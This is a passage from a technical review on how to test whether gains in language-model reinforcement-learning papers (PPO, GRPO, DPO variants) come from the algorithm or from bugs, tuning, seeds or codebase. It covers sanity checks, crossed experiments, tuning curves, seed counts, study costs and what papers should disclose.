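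Wang and colleagues attribute this gain mainly to following changes in value, but the evidence is mixed. When they trained different critics on responses from the same fixed policy, TPPO predicted the direction of change correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss, a small improvement for such a large gain in accuracy. During full training, the signs of TPPO's advantages were correct 15 to 20 percentage points more often than PPO's. Much of the gain might therefore come from more accurate predictions overall rather than better tracking from step to step. The loss also mattered, since a standard critic with cross-entropy beat ordinary PPO, while TPPO with squared error deteriorated early in training.

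In this comparison, VAPO scored at most 0.1 points higher than ordinary PPO on math, and it scored lower on the smaller model. VAPO's fixes may not transfer to other models or training setups, or this team's implementation may differ from the original. Independent researchers have not yet tested TPPO in the same way.

A working critic also lets PPO learn from a single response per prompt. GRPO can't do this, because a lone response's reward always equals its group's average, so its advantage is zero. On the 8-billion-parameter model, PPO scored 37.4% on math with one response per prompt and 37.5% with eight, while TPPO scored 44.9% and 45.9%.

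The 2026 results therefore favor a narrower claim than the one in *Back to Basics*. Critic-free methods match ordinary PPO on math while using less memory, and they have clearly beaten PPO runs with poor settings. But *TPPO* compares a repaired PPO with GRPO and leaves out DAPO and Dr. GRPO, which contain the best-known repairs to GRPO. PPO's lead of 6 to 7 points could shrink if GRPO were repaired too.

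## How can one test whether a result comes from the algorithm or from its implementation?

Bugs, weak baselines, mismatched settings and luck could each explain many of the gains that papers credit to an algorithm. A team planning a comparison can rule out most of these explanations. The tests below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Test | Extra cost | Errors it can catch |
|---|---|---|
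| Checks on a single run | minutes to hours | bugs, mismatched probabilities, a broken baseline |
| Crossing the algorithm with a suspected detail | two more versions to train | gains that belong to the detail |
| Tuning curves | several runs per version | a poorly tuned baseline |
| More seeds | often 5 to 20 runs per version | luck |
| A second codebase | all the final runs again | faults that affect every run in the first codebase |

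### Checks on a single run

Before the first update, every probability ratio should be 1, the KL divergence from the reference model should normally be 0, and DPO's loss should be 0.69 on every pair. Other values can be caused by active dropout, a mismatched temperature, wrong token positions, or differences between the probabilities computed by the sampling and training software. To detect those differences, the training program must compare its own probabilities with the ones the sampler recorded. If it recomputes the old probabilities itself, the ratio is 1 even when the sampler's probabilities were different.

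The next check uses a problem with a known answer. The two-response prompt from the discussion of reward scaling will do, with scores of 0.3 and 0.1, equal reference probabilities and a β of 0.1. If the program doesn't whiten the advantages, the final probability of the better response can point to the error:

| Final probability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| 88% | correct |
| 81% | $k_3$ in the loss, which leads to the forward-KL optimum |
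| 73% | scores halved before the penalty, or β doubled |
| nearly 100% | $k_1$ in the loss, which on average applies no penalty |

Splitting a batch into pieces should not change the total gradient either, apart from rounding. Programs split a batch when it doesn't fit in memory, then add up the gradients from the pieces before updating the model. Comparing the gradient from one piece with the total from eight would catch two bugs described in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026). In DeepSpeed, a library for training on many GPUs, only the first piece's gradients reached the optimizer if the optimizer ran on the CPU. OpenRLHF averaged the loss within each piece and then across pieces. If one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 with an average of 1.0, the correct average is 1.1, but this method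 gives 1.5.

Tests of individual functions can catch errors that don't show up in the training curve. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a bug in the GRPO code of TRL, a training library. When correcting the KL penalty, the code replaced each token's probability ratio with the average over the response. The loss still fell, and the error went unnoticed until a contributor compared the code with DeepSeek's published method. Checking the ratios before the first update would have missed the bug, because every ratio is 1 at that point and so is the average. A test with made-up ratios of 0.5 and 1.5 would have caught it, because the faulty code would return 1 for both tokens.

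The scoring code needs checking too. *SafetyRepro* (2026) compares 612 benchmark results before and after bug fixes in its evaluation code. The code had cut off text on the right and searched for answers only at the start of a response. Average scores changed little, but one result shifted by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even when the scoring code is correct, different decoding settings can reverse a comparison. In *What Broke & Why*, a trained 14-billion-parameter model beat its starting model by 16.7 points when both always picked the most probable token, but lost by 23.6 points when both were allowed to reason at length first. Researchers should evaluate both models with the same script and report when a result depends on the decoding settings.

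Finally, the baseline should reproduce a published score. Henderson and colleagues recommend matching the performance of the original code. A lower score is a good reason to stop and investigate, but a match doesn't prove the baseline is correct, since the published score may come from code with the same bug.

### Crossing the algorithm with a detail

Suppose a paper compares a new algorithm, B, with an old one, A, and only B's program scales the rewards. Training both algorithms with and without scaling gives a two-by-two table. Here are two invented examples:

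| | Example 1, no scaling | Example 1, scaling | Example 2, no scaling | Example 2, scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 50 | 56 | 50 | 51 |
| Algorithm B | 50 | 56 | 48 | 58 |

In the first example, the paper would report a gain of 56 − 50 = 6 points for B. All of it comes from reward scaling, because the algorithms score the same when they use the same scaling.

In the second example, the reported gain would be 58 − 50 = 8 points. Removing scaling from B lowers its score by 10 points, which suggests that scaling explains more than the whole gain. Adding scaling to A raises its score by only 1 point, which suggests that scaling explains an eighth of the gain. B scores 2 points below A when neither uses scaling and 7 points above A when both do, an interaction of 9 points. No fixed share of the gain can be attributed to the algorithm, so the paper should report both differences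 between A and B.

Engstrom and colleagues crossed PPO and TRPO with code-level details in this way. Limozin and colleagues did the same with their two bug fixes, training each version of supervised fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three seeds:

| | Optimizer bug present | Optimizer bug fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss bug present | 48.3 | 53.4 |
| Loss bug fixed | 49.1 | 54.0 |

Fixing the optimizer adds about 5 points and fixing the loss adds less than 1, regardless of which is fixed first. The measured interaction is −0.2 points, but with only three seeds per version, it could plausibly be up to about 2 points in either direction.

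Crossing the algorithms with an implementation detail doesn't reduce the precision of the main comparison. With 12 runs, a team could train each algorithm six times in one configuration, or three times in each of two configurations that differ in that detail. The standard error of the average difference between the algorithms is the same, and the second plan also measures the detail's effect. The standard error of the interaction is twice as large, so detecting an interaction takes four times as many runs as detecting an average effect of the same size.

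Testing every combination of ten details with two options each would require 2,048 versions across two algorithms. One can instead start with four versions by switching all ten details on or off together, then divide the group if this changes the result. Effects in opposite directions could cancel out, so a null result doesn't rule out effects from individual details. Each version also needs its own tuning, as in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments.

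### Best score against number of settings tried

A tuning curve shows the best score a researcher could expect after trying one setting, two settings and so on. *Show Your Work* (2019) recommends reporting this curve rather than only the best result. Researchers can also use the same approach to estimate the tuning budget behind published results. In one case the baselines had apparently received too little tuning, and in another the researchers had used about 18 GPU-days without reporting it.

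Suppose random search over five settings gives A scores of 48, 49, 50, 51 and 52, and gives B scores of 20, 35, 45, 50 and 56. With $B$ scores sorted as $v_1 \le \dots \le v_B$, averaging the best score over every possible set of $n$ settings gives

$$E_n = \sum_{i=n}^{B} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, v_i$$

| Settings tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm A | 50.0 | 51.0 | 51.5 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
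| Algorithm B | 41.2 | 49.9 | 53.1 | 54.8 | 56.0 |

A is the better choice for someone who can try only one or two settings, and B for someone who can try three or more. If one method takes longer to train, the horizontal axis can show GPU-hours instead.

These curves are uncertain. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the original estimator is biased and derived an unbiased one. The original in effect lets a simulated search draw the same setting twice, so it would put B's expected best of five at 53.5 instead of 56. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, found that curves without confidence bands can contradict each other when data are scarce, and constructed bands that don't assume any particular distribution of scores. Such bands need a lot of data. In *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*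 (2025), bands built from 48 settings became uninformative beyond a budget of eight. The paper gets more from the same data by assuming that the loss has a simple shape near its optimum.

If the best value lies at the edge of the search range, as most of the best learning rates did in Google's sweep, the team should widen the range and search again. It should choose settings on validation data, then train new models with those settings and new seeds, and score them on test data. Reusing the best run from the search would preserve any advantage it got from a lucky seed.

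Poor baseline settings can distort a comparison as much as a bug can. Limozin and colleagues retrained the fine-tuning baseline from a paper on SRFT, a method that combines imitation and reinforcement learning. The baseline averaged 48.3 with that paper's settings, which included a learning rate ten times lower than in related work. It averaged 53.8 with the related work's settings, which cut SRFT's lead over fine-tuning from 7.6 points to 2.1.

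### How many seeds are enough?

To detect a true difference of $\Delta$ between two methods, each needs about

$$n \approx \frac{2\sigma^2 (z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{\Delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$. If $\sigma$ is 2 points and $\Delta$ is 3, the formula gives 2 × 4 × 7.84 / 9 ≈ 7 runs per method. It treats $\sigma$ as known, and a t-test that estimates $\sigma$ from the same few runs needs about 9.

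With a $\sigma$ of 5 points, the formula in *What Broke & Why* gives 16 runs per method to detect a 5-point difference, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2. But one table's caption calls a 5-point gain defensible with three seeds, which contradicts both the table and the formula.

A short pilot gives only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. With three runs, the 95% confidence interval extends from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. In Li's repeated DPO runs at 1.5 billion parameters, the three scores were 49.58%, 49.43% and 48.22%. Li reports a standard deviation of 0.61, which comes from dividing the sum of squared deviations by three. Dividing by two, as is usual for a sample of three, gives 0.75, with an interval from 0.4 to 4.7. Since the number of runs needed depends on $\sigma^2$, this pilot leaves that number very uncertain. Results from similar studies can help narrow the range.

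More test questions can't make up for too few training runs. Five models tested on 1,000 questions each give five independent results about a training method, not 5,000. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated one training recipe with different seeds and found that scores varied about twice as much as expected from sampling error alone, which was ±3.4 points on its 1,000-question test. An error bar based only on the number of questions would have left out the larger source of uncertainty.

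Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number needed to compare methods. For each seed, *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) starts all methods from the same checkpoint, gives them the same data splits and analyzes the differences between their scores. If the paired scores have a correlation of $\rho$, pairing multiplies the required number of runs by $1-\rho$. With online methods, the policies soon generate different responses, so the correlation may be too small for pairing to help much.

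Hundal and colleagues calculated 95% intervals with a method that Agarwal and colleagues had proposed in 2021. For each of the 56 Atari games, they drew five runs at random from the five they had, allowing repeats, and then calculated the overall result. They repeated this many times to get the interval. They also estimated the probability that a run from one program would beat a run from another. They counted a program as better only if the interval for this probability excluded 50% and its upper end was above 75%.

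This method works well with five runs per game because there are many games. A language-model study with one training dataset and five seeds has only five runs to resample, so an ordinary t-interval is safer. If the study tests each model on several benchmarks, it should also resample whole models rather than individual benchmark scores, because one lucky training run can raise a model's scores on all the benchmarks. The Atari runs were separate for each game.

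### Repeating the comparison in a second codebase

Limozin and colleagues measured a case in which the choice of codebase changed a published conclusion. Several papers had reported that methods mixing imitation and reinforcement learning beat the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The mixed methods ran in verl, while some of the fine-tuning baselines ran in OpenRLHF with DeepSpeed, so the optimizer bug weakened only the baselines. Fine-tuning in verl scored 53.8, close to the 54.0 from OpenRLHF after both fixes.

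With the corrected fine-tuning stage, the usual sequence averaged 57.0 on six math benchmarks, against 53.2 for the best published mixed method, SRFT. SRFT scored higher on tests outside math, 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues retrained two mixed methods, which scored below their published results, but the corrected sequence also beat the published scores on math.

Comparing training curves helped to locate the bugs. The optimizer bug shifted the average loss and lowered the gradient norm, while the loss bug made the loss more variable without affecting the gradient norm. For a PPO comparison, a team could feed the same recorded responses to both implementations and compare their advantages, losses and gradients before starting full runs.

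Changing the codebase doesn't always change the results. *Periodic Asynchrony* (2025) found accuracy within 1 percentage point across several reinforcement-learning frameworks. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026) got similar results from TRL and Unsloth, a faster alternative, for both DPO and GRPO. They also warn that importing Unsloth modifies a library that TRL uses, so import order can change the behavior of a run meant to use only TRL.

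Agreement between two programs is strong evidence only if they are independent. The DeepSpeed bug could affect TRL, OpenRLHF and Llama-Factory, so all three could have produced the same wrong result. Disagreement can also come from how people use a program. After Hundal and colleagues reported poor PPO scores for Tianshou, its developers traced them to a misleading code example. Developers of two better-scoring libraries found further differences in timeouts and value clipping.

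### What a modest study costs

Suppose a team compares DPO with SGRPO, the GRPO variant in Li's study, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and crosses both with one detail. It assumes a $\sigma$ of 2 points and wants to detect a 3-point difference between any two versions. At Li's running times, the study would need:

| Stage | Runs | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 settings for each of 4 versions | 32 | 50 |
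| 9 new seeds for each version | 36 | 56 |
| Same final runs in a second codebase | 36 | 56 |
| Scoring all the models | – | 27 |
| Total | 104 | 189 |

At $3 per GPU-hour, this costs about $570. Within one codebase, the final runs could detect an average difference of about 2 points between the algorithms, or an interaction of about 4 points. Retuning in the second codebase would take another 50 GPU-hours.

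The compute needed rises quickly with model size. Li's DPO runs took 18 times as many GPU-hours at 7 billion parameters, even though they trained only a small set of added weights. If SGRPO's compute grew equally fast, the same study would need roughly 3,000 GPU-hours for training at that size.

### When only a few runs are affordable

The single-run checks fit any compute budget. After that, it usually makes sense to use compute on the baseline before the new method, because researchers tend to have tuned the new method during development. A limited crossed experiment on a smaller model can show whether a detail matters, though the ranking may change with model size.

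With three runs per method and a $\sigma$ of 2 points, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 6 points or more. The wording of a claim should reflect this:

| Evidence | A claim it supports |
|---|---|
| One run each, B ahead by 2 points | "B scored 2 points higher in a single run. We did not measure variation between runs." |
| Three seeds each, B ahead by 2, interval from −2.5 to 6.5 | "The data are compatible with a small loss or a substantial gain." |
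| Nine seeds each, B ahead by 3, interval from 1 to 5 | "B outperformed A in this codebase, on this model and task." |
| The same result in a second codebase, with and without the detail | "B's advantage did not depend on this detail or on the codebase." |

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) is a good example of careful wording. It had one run per condition, so it describes its comparisons as descriptive and states that firm conclusions would require at least five seeds. It also notes that successive steps of one training run aren't independent observations.

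### What a paper should disclose

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* asks researchers to archive the actual values of their settings. For comparisons of preference-training methods, the most useful disclosures are:

- **Code:** the exact version of every library, and whether all methods used the same program.
- **Rewards:** how the program scales or clips scores, whether it does so before or after the KL penalty, and how it scores unfinished responses.
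- **KL penalty:** the estimator, its place in the reward or the loss, β and any schedule for it, and how the reference model changes.
- **Advantages and value function:** the baseline, $\lambda$, any whitening and the batch or group it covers, the value function's starting weights, and value clipping.
- **Updates:** how the loss averages over tokens, the clipping range, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer's settings, the responses per batch and per gradient step, and the number of steps per batch.
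- **Sampling:** temperature, length limit, dropout, and the numerical precision of the sampling and training software.
- **Tuning:** the range searched, the number of settings and GPU-hours for each method including the baseline, and the data used to choose the winner.
- **Seeds:** what each seed controls, and the score of every run, including failed ones.
- **Evaluation:** prompts, decoding settings, answer extraction, any judge model, and the number of test questions.
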